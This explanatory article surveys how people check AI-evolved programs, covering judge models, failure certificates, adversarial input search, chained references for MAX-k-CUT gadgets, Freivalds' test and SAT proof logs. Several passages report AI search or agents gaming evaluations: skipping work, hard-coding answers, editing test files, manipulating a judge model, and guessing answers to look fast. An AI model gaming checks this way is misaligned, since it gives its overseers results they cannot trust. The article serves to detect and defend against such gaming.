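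The lab also suggests comparing a kernel's time with the limits of the hardware, which doesn't require a reference. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion a second in a common 16-bit format, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel with a shorter measured time has probably skipped work. The check takes little compute at any size, but it would miss a kernel that skips half the work and takes 0.2 milliseconds. The limit also assumes the ordinary method, and a new algorithm that needs fewer operations could beat it and still be correct. In algorithm discovery, a suspicious time is therefore only a reason to look more closely.

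### A second model as judge

A language model can read a candidate's code and look for shortcuts that tests would miss. Lange and colleagues tuned three such judges, each on 30 kernels, half of them correct. The judges were 82% accurate on compilation errors, 80% on memory errors and 73% on numerical errors, where guessing would give 50%. In each round of the search, models proposed eight kernels and the judges chose four to run on a GPU. For kernels that compute outputs, the share that proved valid rose from 55–70% to 80–85%. The filtering saved testing time, but these results don't show how often the judges would catch a kernel that the GPU tests wrongly accept.

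There is better evidence that a judge model can catch blatant cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave AI agents programming problems in an environment that let them easily hard-code the test answers or edit the test files. A judge model was very good at detecting the unambiguous cases, and withheld tests improved detection very little. But both tricks are easy to see in the code, and a missing boundary check is much less obvious. A judge may overlook it for the same reason the model that wrote the code did.

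Asking a model to criticize its own work is a less reliable way to reduce reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* found that self-criticism reduced reward hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench, and in some settings it increased reward hacking.

A search can also learn to manipulate a model inside the evaluator. In one experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could put questions to a cheap language model that knew it. The best programs ended up with questions that tricked the model into revealing the function. The team then allowed only yes-or-no answers, but the cheap model often got these wrong. A judge that reads source code is open to similar manipulation, because it also reads whatever the comments say. (The search for MAX-k-CUT constructions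 in the next section used a judge model too.)

### Learning from rejected candidates

*Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting* (Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh, 2026) uses failed candidates to restrict what the search may try next. It translates two functions of Geant4, a toolkit for simulating particles, from CPU code into GPU code. One computes what happens when a photon scatters off an electron, and the other assigns energy and motion to the fragments of an atomic nucleus.

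In this system, a "certificate" records a failure rather than confirming an answer. When a candidate breaks a requirement, the system records which choices conflicted, which requirement they broke and the evidence. It then derives a restriction, such as a ban on that combination of choices, and checks that the restriction is justified. If the language model proposes the same combination again, the control code rejects or repairs it. A warning in the prompt wouldn't guarantee this, because the model may not follow it.

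The team compared searches over execution settings with and without these certificates, using the same correctness checks:

| | Without certificates | With certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that pass the required checks | 55% | 90% |
| Pass and raise throughput by over 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Pass and raise throughput by over 20% | 30% | 35% |
| Best throughput gain on withheld inputs | 66.5% | 68.6% |

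Certificates cut the model cost per passing proposal by 10.7%. All the pass rates are multiples of 5%, so the comparison may rest on as few as 20 proposals on each side. The best result barely changed, which suggests that certificates mostly reduced wasted attempts. Both searches used the same checks, so certificates don't make an accepted program more trustworthy.

Trust has to come from the checks, which were unusually varied. Lean proofs established that the GPU code processes each input exactly once and with the right sequence of random numbers. Other tools checked for memory and synchronization errors, and differential tests compared outputs with the original code. Physics checks confirmed that the results obey conservation laws. These checks need no reference, so they can work at any size. Jha and colleagues say that acceptance means passing all these checks within their stated limits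 and does not establish equivalence on every input.

### Searching for inputs that expose the winner

A second search can look for inputs on which the first search's winner does badly. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, built a tool that takes an original program and its AI-evolved replacement, and works in three stages:

1. It extracts the input parameters from the evaluator's code, and an AI agent works out which values are valid. The tool confirms this by running the original program on samples.
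2. Four agents modify inputs, each looking for one kind of weakness: a crash or invalid result, a longer running time, higher memory use, or a lower-quality answer. The tool runs both programs and favours inputs on which the new one does worse. It also records how often each line of the new program runs, and skips inputs that only repeat behaviour it has already seen.
3. It groups the failures by the function that dominated the run, so that a hundred versions of one bug count once.

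The team tested 30 evolved programs for five computer-systems tasks and found 49 distinct weaknesses. Of these, 25 concerned running time, 11 memory, 7 correctness and 6 answer quality. Random testing and a single general-purpose agent found fewer weaknesses in the same six hours, and none of the alternatives found any in answer quality.

One of the crashes depended on the size of the input. The task was to decide how many copies of each "expert", a component of some language models, to place on a group of GPUs. The original program assigned one copy at a time. The evolved program assigned copies in batches of 20 from a list of the busiest experts. With 8 experts and 288 copies to place, the list had only 8 entries, so the program read past its end and crashed.

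Zhou and colleagues then put the tool inside an evolutionary search and penalized every candidate for which it found a weakness. The benchmark scores changed as follows:

| Task | Original | Evolved | Evolved with the tool in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing models on GPUs | 21.89 | 26.25 | 21.89 |
| Ordering database transactions | 2,725 | 4,081 | 2,832 |
| Balancing experts | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
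| Reordering tables for a model's cache | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

The whole gain disappeared on the first task, and on the second it shrank from about 50% to 4%. Performance on the third task improved with the tool, so the penalty doesn't always reduce it. Warning the model in its prompt about the four weaknesses did not prevent them.

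The tool found no weaknesses in the final programs, but the search had selected them for passing the tool's checks. A weakness that the tool tends to miss could survive the search, just as one that ordinary tests miss could. The tool also has to run the original program on each input it compares, so it can only check small inputs when that program is slow.

### Checking the winner again outside the loop

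The last check should therefore be one that has never influenced the search. It can take far more computing time than the tests inside the loop, because few programs need it. In the example of 10,000 candidates, a team that checks from the top of the ranking down finds a correct program by the 41st attempt. At 100 compute-hours per check, this takes at most 4,100 hours, while checking every candidate would take a million. For mathematical discoveries, Nagda and colleagues require either a proof that a computer can check on its own or certification by an expert.

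An exact check can run inside the search loop if it is fast enough. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) searches for controllers, the programs that steer a machine, and accepts one only if its accompanying certificate passes an exact check. The language model can propose any candidate because it has no control over what the checker accepts. The experiments varied only numerical settings within fixed forms of controller and certificate, a much narrower search than one that rewrites whole programs. Even an exact checker gives no protection if the search can change the statement being checked.

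## Building faster references step by step

In their 2025 work on problems that are hard even to approximate, Nagda and colleagues replaced a slow reference with faster ones in several steps. AlphaEvolve was searching for small graphs, but the program that scored each graph became too slow as the graphs grew, so the team had AlphaEvolve speed up that program too.

### What a gadget is and how to score it

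The MAX-k-CUT problem is to divide the vertices of a graph into k groups so that as many edges as possible join different groups. These edges are said to be *cut*. The problem is NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has an efficient algorithm. Efficient algorithms can find cuts close to the best one, but Nagda and colleagues proved that for k = 4, even guaranteeing a cut within a factor of 0.987 of the best is NP-hard. The previous record was 0.9883, and a lower number is a stronger result.

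Their proof starts from equations of the form x + y + z = b, in which only the remainder after division by k counts. The computer scientist Johan Håstad had proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish a system in which nearly all the equations can hold at once from one in which barely more than 1/k of them can. The proof replaces each equation with a *gadget*, a small graph in which three vertices stand for x, y and z, and the group a vertex belongs to stands for the variable's value. The other vertices are helpers, some of which mark which group counts as 0, which as 1 and so on, since the cut problem treats all groups alike. In a good gadget, the best cut is larger when the equation holds than when it fails, so an algorithm that approximated MAX-k-CUT too well could tell Håstad's two kinds of system apart.

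For k = 3, AlphaEvolve's gadget for x + y + z = 0 has 9 vertices and 18 edges. If the equation holds, some division cuts all 18 edges, and if it fails, no division cuts more than 16. The gadgets for remainders 1 and 2 each have 14 vertices and 53 edges, and the best division cuts 48 edges if the equation holds and at most 46 if it fails. With one equation of each type, the best cut has 18 + 48 + 48 = 114 edges if all three hold, and at most 18 + 46 + 46 = 110 if only one holds. The ratio 110/114 is about 0.965, so it is NP-hard to approximate MAX-3-CUT to within that factor. This improved on 0.9853, the best earlier result from gadgets, but a proof by other means had already reached a stronger 0.941.

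To score a gadget, a program has to find these maximum values. The brute-force method tries every way of placing m vertices in k groups, which makes k^m assignments:

| | MAX-3-CUT | MAX-4-CUT |
|---|---|---|
| Vertices in the largest gadget | 14 | 19 |
| Assignments to try | 4.8 million | 275 billion |
| Hardness factor proved | 0.965 | 0.987 |

A computer can easily do either calculation once, but the search has to repeat it many times because AlphaEvolve evolves a program that itself tries many gadgets. The starting program that Nagda and colleagues print spends 1,000 seconds making random changes to a gadget and scoring each result. For k = 3, the search already slowed down significantly at 11 vertices, but larger gadgets consistently gave better results.

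### A search for a faster scoring program

The team set up a separate AlphaEvolve search to improve the scoring program, with the brute-force program as the reference. The test instances were graphs from 20 random models with varying amounts of planted structure, such as a good division deliberately hidden in the graph. The goal was to maximize the number of vertices a program could handle in an average of one second.

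A program that returns a plausible number without finding the true maximum could easily win such a contest. To guard against this, Nagda and colleagues required each candidate to give the right answers on the test instances and had a judge model read the code and certify it as correct. Either check alone let wrong programs through, but the team found on human inspection that the two together were enough.

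They don't say which faults each check missed, but the two could complement each other. Suppose a candidate starts from a random division and moves single vertices between groups as long as the cut improves. It may find the best cut on every test graph, but a reader of the code would see that it isn't guaranteed to find the best cut. An indexing mistake deep in the code is harder to spot by reading, but the first test may expose it. The finding comes from only two searches, one for each k, and the team gives no error rates, so it is weak evidence that the same pair of checks would be enough elsewhere.

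### Where the test answers came from

The tests needed correct answers to compare with, and above a certain size the brute-force program could not supply them. Nagda and colleagues then used earlier programs from the same search, which had passed both checks and were fast enough to label larger instances. As an algorithm, the method looks roughly like this:

1. Take the brute-force program as the current reference, and find the largest size it can handle in the time available.
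2. Generate test instances up to that size, and store the current reference's answers.
3. Search for faster programs, rejecting any that disagree with a stored answer or that the judge model considers wrong.
4. Make the fastest accepted program the new reference.
5. Find the largest size that the new reference can handle in the time available, and go back to step 2.

The team describes this as relying "inductively" on the earlier programs, but it is weaker than a proof by induction. Suppose brute force can label instances of up to 12 vertices, so the first accepted program has been tested only up to that size. If the program is fast enough for 15 vertices, it supplies the answers for 13, 14 and 15 in the next round, though nobody has checked it at those sizes. Every round extends the reference to untested sizes in this way.

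Integer overflow is one way such a jump can go wrong. For k = 4, a program might number the assignments with a signed 32-bit integer. With 15 vertices there are 1,073,741,824 assignments, which fits. With 16 there are 2^32, which typically wraps around to 0, so a loop over all the assignments would never run. If such a program becomes the reference and labels 16-vertex instances, the tests will reject every correct candidate at that size and accept only those that repeat the mistake.

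### How the programs became 10,000 times faster

For k = 3, most of the speedup came from using the hardware more efficiently. The winning program still did work proportional to 3^m, but it passed that work to a highly optimized array operation in NumPy, a numerical library for Python. Only about 3^(m/3) steps remained in slow Python code, which for 14 vertices is about 170 steps, compared with 4.8 million assignments. At that size, the program ran about 10,000 times faster than brute force.

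For k = 4, the winning program used *branch and bound*. It places vertices one at a time and remembers the best complete division found so far. If a partial division can't beat that record however the remaining vertices are placed, the program abandons it. For example, abandoning a division after placing 9 of 19 vertices avoids checking 4^10 assignments, or about a million. With some lower-level improvements, the program was 10,000 times faster at 19 vertices than a brute-force program compiled for speed.

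These gains extend the range of sizes only modestly. If the running time grows by a factor of k with each added vertex, a 10,000-fold speedup allows eight more vertices for k = 3 and six more for k = 4. Scoring one 19-vertex gadget still took about a second, and AlphaEvolve took much longer than before to find any useful gadget.

Branch and bound also introduces a new kind of mistake. If the program underestimates what a partial division could still achieve, it may discard the branch that contains the best cut and report too low a maximum. The error appears only on graphs where the best cut lies in a discarded branch. In the MAX-3-CUT example, suppose the true maximum for a failed equation were 47 in the two larger gadgets and the program reported 46. The true ratio would be 112/114, or 0.982, but the program would give 0.965. Because the gadget search looks for low ratios, it would favour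 the gadgets on which the scoring program made this mistake. For this reason, Nagda and colleagues also inspected the final programs by hand, in case they were correct only on the kinds of graph in the test set.

### How errors pass along the chain

Suppose a chain has five stages, and each accepted program has a 98% chance of being correct at the sizes where it will serve as the reference. If the stages are independent, the chance that all five are correct is

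0.98^5 ≈ 0.904,

or about 90%. With ten stages it falls to 82%. Smaller jumps in size make each stage safer, but the chain then needs more of them.

The stages are unlikely to be independent, since later programs are based on earlier ones and similar models write and judge them all. If the programs are wrong only when they inherit a mistake from the first, the chance that the whole chain is correct may be closer to 98% than to 90%. But an inherited mistake is much harder to discover. If the programs were independent, an error in the second would probably show up as a disagreement with the third. Programs that share a mistake agree with each other, so estimating reliability from the rate of agreement gives a figure that is too high.

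Two precautions take little effort. The team can compare every new program with the original brute-force program, not just with its predecessor, at all the sizes brute force can handle. It can also run brute force for several hours on a few large instances and reuse the answers in all later rounds.

For MAX-k-CUT, one can also build large instances with known answers by joining smaller solved graphs. If two graphs share a single vertex, the best cut value of the combined graph is the sum of their separate best cut values, because the groups in one graph can be renamed until the shared vertex matches. Joining two 12-vertex graphs solved by brute force therefore gives a 23-vertex instance with a known answer. Such instances would catch the overflow described above, but their special structure means they might not expose a bad pruning rule.

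### Checking during the search and at acceptance

The theorems do not depend on any of the fast programs, because Nagda and colleagues checked the final gadgets before publication with a brute-force algorithm that goes through all the assignments. Since the fast program took about a second on a 19-vertex gadget and was 10,000 times faster, brute force would take nearly three hours. That is far too long to repeat throughout the search, but practical to do once. One check is enough for MAX-4-CUT, because the gadgets for the four possible remainders differ only in the order of their marker vertices.

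A check during the search mainly has to rank candidates well enough to guide it. If the check overrates a gadget, the search wastes time, and brute force exposes the error at the end. If the check underrates a gadget, the search may discard a better result without anyone knowing, but the theorem the team publishes is still true. A check at acceptance has to be sound, because an error there would produce a false theorem.

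In a 2026 follow-up, Nagda and colleagues used a similar division of labour on Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n for which every graph with n vertices contains either r vertices all joined to each other or s vertices with no edges between them. A graph with neither pattern proves that R(r, s) is larger than the graph's number of vertices. The programs that AlphaEvolve evolved used approximate counts of these patterns to find such graphs quickly, but a program earned a positive score only if its main graph contained neither pattern. The search improved the lower bounds for nine Ramsey numbers, including R(4, 20), whose bound rose from 234 to 237.

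The brute-force check covers the gadgets, but it doesn't establish that the fast scoring programs are correct in general. Anyone using the branch-and-bound program on new graphs would have to rely on the tests, the judge model's opinion and the human inspection. The theorems also depend on the lifting argument, which people wrote. People also wrote the paper's separate proof about random graphs, and Uriel Feige found an error in an earlier version of it.

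### When brute force is too slow even once

At three hours for 19 vertices, brute force would need about 1.3 years for 25 vertices and 1,300 years for 30.

When even one brute-force run would take too long, there is no independent way to check the last reference in the chain. Separate teams could write fast programs that use different methods and compare their answers at full size. Agreement between these programs would be better evidence than agreement between programs derived from the same one, but it would not be a proof. To get a proof, someone would have to prove the fast program correct or have it produce evidence that a simpler program can check.

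Someone might also find a faster exact method. Nobody has shown that scoring a gadget must take exponential time, and *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which usually supports such claims. For now this doesn't help in practice, since Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm for the same problem is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*).

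### Avoiding the slow calculation

Other parts of the 2025 paper did not need a chain of references. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of places, one gadget had 12 vertices and required about 11! (40 million) checks, which a carefully written program completed in roughly a second. In the simpler gadget that the final proof uses, a tour has length at most 10 if the equation holds and at least 11 if it fails. The team's general formula turns the value 10 into (91 + 20)/(90 + 20), so it is NP-hard to approximate the shortest tour to within a factor of 111/110. The previous gadget had a value of 13, which gives 117/116.

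Nagda and colleagues avoided the exponential step altogether for a question about random graphs. They needed a graph in which every vertex has four edges and some division of the vertices into two groups cuts an unusually large share of the edges. The graph also had to be a *Ramanujan graph*, which means it resembles a random graph in a precise sense that a computer can test quickly. Finding the best division of a large graph by brute force is infeasible, because a graph with 124 vertices has about 2^123 divisions.

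So the team had AlphaEvolve search for a graph and a division together. The scoring program confirmed that the graph was Ramanujan and counted the edges the division cut. The best graph had 124 vertices and 248 edges, and its division cut 226 of them, or 91.1%, compared with 87.5% for the best earlier example. There may be a better division, but that would only strengthen the result. With the same method, the team found a 163-vertex graph in which 74 vertices have no edges between them. Earlier work had used graphs of at most 12 vertices.

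This works because the team only had to show that a good division exists, and one example does that. Likewise, a single assignment can show that a gadget reaches 48 when its equation holds. But the proof also requires that no assignment exceed 46 when the equation fails, and no single example can show that. Similarly, one graph is enough to prove a lower bound on a Ramsey number, but an upper bound requires a proof that no suitable graph exists.

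## Checking each answer at full size

Anyone could count the edges cut by the division of the 124-vertex graph, so nobody had to trust the program that found the graph and the division. Users of many other programs can also check each answer as it comes out, instead of establishing once that the program is right on every input. The check must take much less computation than finding the answer and must not call the reference, so that it works at sizes where nobody could run the reference even once.

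### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about 2n³ operations. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s that checking a product takes far fewer. Given A, B and a claimed product C, the test works like this:

1. Draw a column r of n random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute Br, and multiply the result by A to get A(Br).
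3. Compute Cr.
4. Reject C if the two columns differ anywhere. Otherwise go back to step 1, and accept C after k rounds without a difference.

If C = AB, the two columns always agree, so the test never rejects a correct product. If C is wrong, each round misses the error with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C. Then A(Br) − Cr = Dr, and a round misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. Since C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry d_ij, and the i-th entry of Dr is

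(Dr)_i = d_ij r_j + s,

where s depends only on the other bits. Suppose we draw r_j last, so s is already fixed. The entry equals s if r_j = 0 and s + d_ij if r_j = 1. These two numbers differ, so at most one of them is zero, and r_j has a 1/2 chance of avoiding it. After k independent rounds, a wrong product survives with probability at most 2^(−k).

Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, at about 2n² operations each. For n = 10,000, twenty rounds take 1.2 × 10^10 operations, compared with 2 × 10^12 for the ordinary product, and the error probability is below one in a million. At a billion operations a second, the times are:

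| n | Ordinary product | Twenty rounds of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 46,341 | 55 hours | 4 minutes |

The second row shows the size at which 32-bit cell positions overflow. On a GPU, the saving in time is smaller than the saving in operations, because memory speed limits how fast the GPU can multiply a matrix by a column. Testing all twenty columns together helps because the GPU then reads each matrix less often.

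The 3/N bound for differential testing holds only for inputs like those the generator draws. Freivalds' bound holds for the particular A and B that the user has, because the only randomness is in r. It also holds for every wrong C, including one with a single wrong cell among 100 million. (The same reasoning underlies random tests of polynomial identities.)

The candidate must commit to C before the evaluator draws r. If it knew a column r whose first bit was 1, it could put A(Br) in the first column of C and zeros everywhere else. That C would pass the round and take only about 4n² operations to compute. A search that rewards speed could well find this trick if the evaluator left its random seed where candidates could read it.

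The bound also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded decimals, A(Br) and Cr almost never agree exactly, so the test needs a threshold. For n = 10,000, each entry of Cr adds up about 5,000 cells of C and their rounding errors. If these errors are independent, their sum is typically about 70 times (the square root of 5,000) as large as a single error, and the threshold has to allow for that. A fault that shifts one cell by ten times its normal rounding error would probably pass, although a cell-by-cell comparison with an accurate reference could catch it.

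### Using a program to check itself

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalized this idea. Suppose a program P is meant to compute a function f, and a user wants to know whether P(x) is right for one input x. Their *program checker* may call P on other inputs, and must meet two conditions:

- if P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with high probability;
- if P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability.

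If P(x) is right but P is wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. Not counting its calls to P, it must also run faster than any known program for f, so it can't just recompute f.

Their best-known example is graph isomorphism, the question of whether two graphs G and H are the same except for the names of their vertices. If P answers yes, the checker uses further calls to P to match the vertices one at a time, then confirms that the edges agree. If P answers no, the checker picks G or H at random, shuffles the names of its vertices, and runs P to test whether the result is isomorphic to G. A correct P answers yes exactly when the checker picked G. But if G and H are really isomorphic, the shuffled graph carries no information about which one was picked, so P's answer matches the pick only half the time. A wrong "no" passes twenty rounds of this test with probability below one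 in a million.

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld added two related tools in 1990. A *self-tester* estimates how often P is wrong on random inputs without using a reference. A *self-corrector* takes a program that is right on most inputs and uses it to get the right answer on any particular input with high probability. For matrix multiplication, the tester can multiply random pairs of matrices and apply Freivalds' test to each product. The corrector draws two random matrices R and S and uses the identity

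AB = (A − R)(B − S) + (A − R)S + R(B − S) + RS.

If the entries are integers modulo a prime, each of the four products on the right is of two uniformly random matrices, whatever A and B are. If P is wrong on 1% of random pairs, it computes all four products correctly at least 96% of the time. Freivalds' test can then check the sum. If the sum fails, the corrector tries again with new R and S.

This protects users from a candidate that fails only on rare values. But it takes four multiplications instead of one, so a candidate less than four times as fast as the old program saves no time. It also can't correct a fault such as the overflow at n = 46,341, which makes nearly every product of that size wrong.

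### Certifying algorithms

An answer is often easier to check if the program supplies evidence for it. A *certifying algorithm* produces with each output a certificate that the output "has not been compromised by a bug". Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and co-authors gave the standard account of these algorithms in 2011, and *Proving an Execution of an Algorithm Correct?* (Davenport, 2024) quotes this definition from them.

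*GraphTrials* (2024) restates the formal definition. A predicate W takes an input x, an output y and a certificate (or "witness") w. If W(x, y, w) is true, y must be the correct output for x. W must also be fast to evaluate, and there must be a simple proof that y is correct whenever W(x, y, w) is true.

A single example can't show that nothing better exists, but a certificate sometimes can. A *matching* is a set of edges in a graph, no two of which share a vertex, and the task is to find the largest one. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes a certificate called an odd-set cover. It gives each vertex a whole-number label so that every edge either touches a vertex labelled 1 or joins two vertices that share a label of 2 or more. If n_i vertices have label i, no matching can have more edges than

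n_1 + ⌊n_2/2⌋ + ⌊n_3/2⌋ + …,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Each edge of a matching either uses up a vertex labelled 1 or uses up two vertices with the same higher label.

In a graph made of three triangles and a central vertex joined to all their corners, the largest matching has four edges, although ten vertices are enough for five. Suppose the centre is labelled 1 and the triangles are labelled 2, 3 and 4, with all three corners of a triangle sharing its label. The formula gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, so a program that returns a matching of four edges with these labels has proved that no larger matching exists. The checker only has to go through the edges and count the labels.

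The algorithm for finding a maximum matching is one of the more complex in LEDA, a library of graph algorithms, but its checker fits on one page, according to *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013). The paper presents a method for proving such checkers correct.

### SAT solvers and proof logs

The most developed use of certificates is in SAT solvers, which take a formula whose variables are true or false and decide whether some assignment makes the formula true. Engineers use them to check circuits and software, among other things. The formula is usually a list of *clauses*, each of which requires at least one of several conditions to hold. If the solver finds a satisfying assignment, a simple program can substitute the values and check every clause. If the solver reports that no such assignment exists, the user has nothing to substitute, and trying all 2^n assignments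 of n variables is infeasible when n is large.

Solvers therefore write a *proof log*, a list of new clauses that they deduced on the way to the answer. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The solver first logs clause 5, which is just "x". To check it, the checker assumes x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which breaks clause 2, so x must be true. Next the solver logs the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. The checker finds that clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 fails, so the original four clauses have no solution. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found its steps.

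DRAT, the usual format for these logs, also lets a solver delete clauses it no longer needs and add some that don't follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding them can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. A DRAT log doesn't record which earlier clauses justify each step, so the checker has to search for them. A related format, LRAT, lists them, which makes checking much faster.

The annual SAT Competition has required proofs in its main track since 2016, according to *Certifying Incremental SAT Solving* (Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues). In 2025 it gave each solver 5,000 seconds per formula and the checking software 45,000, and it counted a formula as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking took roughly as long as solving and that some large proofs caused memory problems. In 2014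 a few proof logs exceeded 100 gigabytes, according to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT*.

Better checkers can reduce checking time. Philipp had AI agents write an LRAT checker and prove it correct. On proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, it was as fast as the best unverified checker when it used one processor thread, and took 38% of that checker's time when it used eight.

### How people checked AI-evolved solvers

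SATLUTION, a system from Nvidia and the University of Maryland, used language models to evolve entire SAT solvers, starting from five human-written ones. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage check. Each new version first had to compile and run on 115 simple formulas without crashing or giving an obviously wrong answer. It then ran on harder formulas with known answers, where the evaluator tested every satisfying assignment and used a DRAT checker to verify every claim of unsatisfiability. Only versions that passed both stages went on to the speed test.

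Over 70 rounds, 4 versions failed the answer or proof checks, 11 crashed on some formulas, and 9 became much slower. The best version solved 347 formulas from the 2025 competition, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same machines. No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas. The tests took about 90,000 processor-hours, which Yu and colleagues price at $9,000 to $13,500. That is several times the $1,938 they spent on the language models.

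An earlier trial shows why the checks were necessary. It had no written rules about correctness, and 7 of its 20 rounds failed. Some edits made the solver stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable, which is fast and often right. The search wasn't fully automatic, because people had to step in to deal with wrong answers and memory errors.

*IC3-Evolve* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides an even clearer case of a check that stopped a false improvement. It evolved a program that decides whether a hardware design can ever reach a forbidden state. The program must support each answer with a certificate. If the design can reach a forbidden state, the certificate is a sequence of steps that a simulator can replay. Otherwise it is an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every possible step and rules out the forbidden states. The paper reports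 an edit that appeared to solve 9 more of the 100 test problems. The system rejected the edit because its certificates failed, whereas a search based only on performance would have kept it.

Checking each answer also lets people use programs that no one would accept as correct in general. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had an AI agent write a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37. One solver recognizes formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and shows that they need more rooks than the rows can hold. It doesn't have to work on any other formula, because a checker examines every answer and users can give other formulas to a different solver.

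On average, these specialists were 12 times as fast as the best of four past competition winners without checking the answers, but only 5 times as fast with checking. Checking also reduced the share of families with at least a hundredfold speedup from 27% to 14%. Smaller speedups are expected when checking takes a large part of the total time. If solving takes 100 seconds and checking takes 50, a solver that is a hundred times faster cuts the total from 150 seconds to 51, about a threefold speedup. A faster solver can also produce a shorter proof, but if the proof is still long, finding the answer quickly reduces the total time only a little.

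A general-purpose solver built from more than a hundred of the specialists won the SAT track at the 2026 competition. In the 2025 results, the SAT category covered satisfiable formulas, whose answers take the least computation to check. A different solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, won the main track overall, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026).

Some AI-written solvers still rely on testing alone, partly because proof logs are hard to add. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), an AI agent wrote an SMT solver, which handles arithmetic as well as logic. Proof generation was the hardest part and still failed on some problems. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) describes CoreForge, an AI-written MaxSAT solver, which looks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Its developers tested it on random inputs and on competition problems with known best answers, and the final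 versions gave no wrong answers in these tests. The results are evidence that the solver is reliable, but they don't certify its answer to any new problem. CRIL's results page for a 2026 contest in a related field, *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), warns that an unsatisfiable answer is "not reliable" if the only check is that no other solver found a solution.

### A valid proof about the wrong formula

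A proof log covers the formula, but people usually care about the problem it represents. In Akiba (2025), a team at a programming contest had to map an unknown maze and described it to a SAT solver as a formula. An AI search then rewrote the code that produces the formula, and the solving time on a 24-room maze fell from 127 seconds to 13. If such a rewrite dropped a constraint, the solver could return a valid assignment that describes an impossible maze. If it added a false constraint, the solver could correctly prove that the formula has no solution even though the original problem has one. Testing the finished maze against the original clues would catch the dropped constraint but not the false one.

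Philipp found an actual case in Sundance, a solver for program verification. Its input may contain temporary assumptions that later commands withdraw. Sundance ignored those commands, so it answered "unsatisfiable" when the only contradiction came from a withdrawn assumption. Its proof passed a verified checker because the proof was valid for the formula Sundance had constructed. To catch such an error, the checker has to read the user's original input itself.

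### Metamorphic tests

When a program offers no certificate and nobody knows a cheap check, a tester can still run it several times at full size and compare the answers with each other. This is *metamorphic testing*. It relies on a relation that the correct answers must satisfy. For matrix multiplication, a test might go as follows:

1. Run the candidate on A and B and keep the output C.
2. Shuffle the rows of A to get A′.
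3. Run the candidate on A′ and B.
4. Reject the candidate if the new output is not C with its rows shuffled in the same way.

This would usually catch the textbook kernel that leaves out the last cell at side 4,097. If the shuffle moves the last row to the top, the second run computes the missing value, and it won't match whatever the first run left in that cell.

The test would miss a kernel that adds up only the first half of each sum, because it makes the same mistake in both runs. A second test catches this mistake by shuffling the columns of A and the rows of B in the same way, which leaves AB unchanged but changes which terms fall in the first half. This test needs a tolerance when the arithmetic is rounded. A kernel that returns only zeros passes both tests, but Freivalds' test would reject it unless AB is zero.

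Metamorphic tests are most useful where nothing as strong as Freivalds' test exists, as with the branch-and-bound program for MAX-k-CUT. Renaming a graph's vertices must not change its maximum cut, and adding an edge can raise the maximum by at most one and never lower it. A faulty pruning rule might break one of these relations on a 19-vertex graph, which would reveal the fault without a brute-force run. But a program that makes consistent mistakes can satisfy every relation a tester thinks of.

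### Answers without a cheap check

Certificates are hardest to find for claims that nothing better exists. Certifying that a solution is optimal requires both the solution and a proof that no other solution is better. Philipp's agents modified clingo, a widely used solver for logic programs, to log both, which raised its running time by about 16%. Philipp also found that clasp, clingo's search engine, could report a wrong optimum on certain inputs, so the logs are worth having.

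The same approach could in principle certify the gadget claim that no division cuts more than 46 edges. Someone would write "some division cuts at least 47" as a formula and have a solver prove it unsatisfiable. But the proof might be very long. Green and colleagues note that the method behind most modern SAT solvers can need exponentially large proofs for some kinds of formula, and nobody has shown that every unsatisfiable formula has a short certificate of any kind.

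In other fields, programs don't produce the evidence. Multiplying the factors of a polynomial back together checks that their product is correct, but it doesn't show that none of them can be factored further. Davenport knew of no factorization program that gives any evidence of this. He also points out that some of the evidence would be fairly easy to record, so programs may lack certificates only because nobody has asked for them.

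When a check exists, it adds work to every run. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, twenty rounds of Freivalds' test add 0.6% to the operations of an ordinary multiplication. Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) report that certification added 34% to the winning program's time in a hardware verification contest. For SAT solvers, certification can double the total time. A proof that the program is correct would add no time to the runs.

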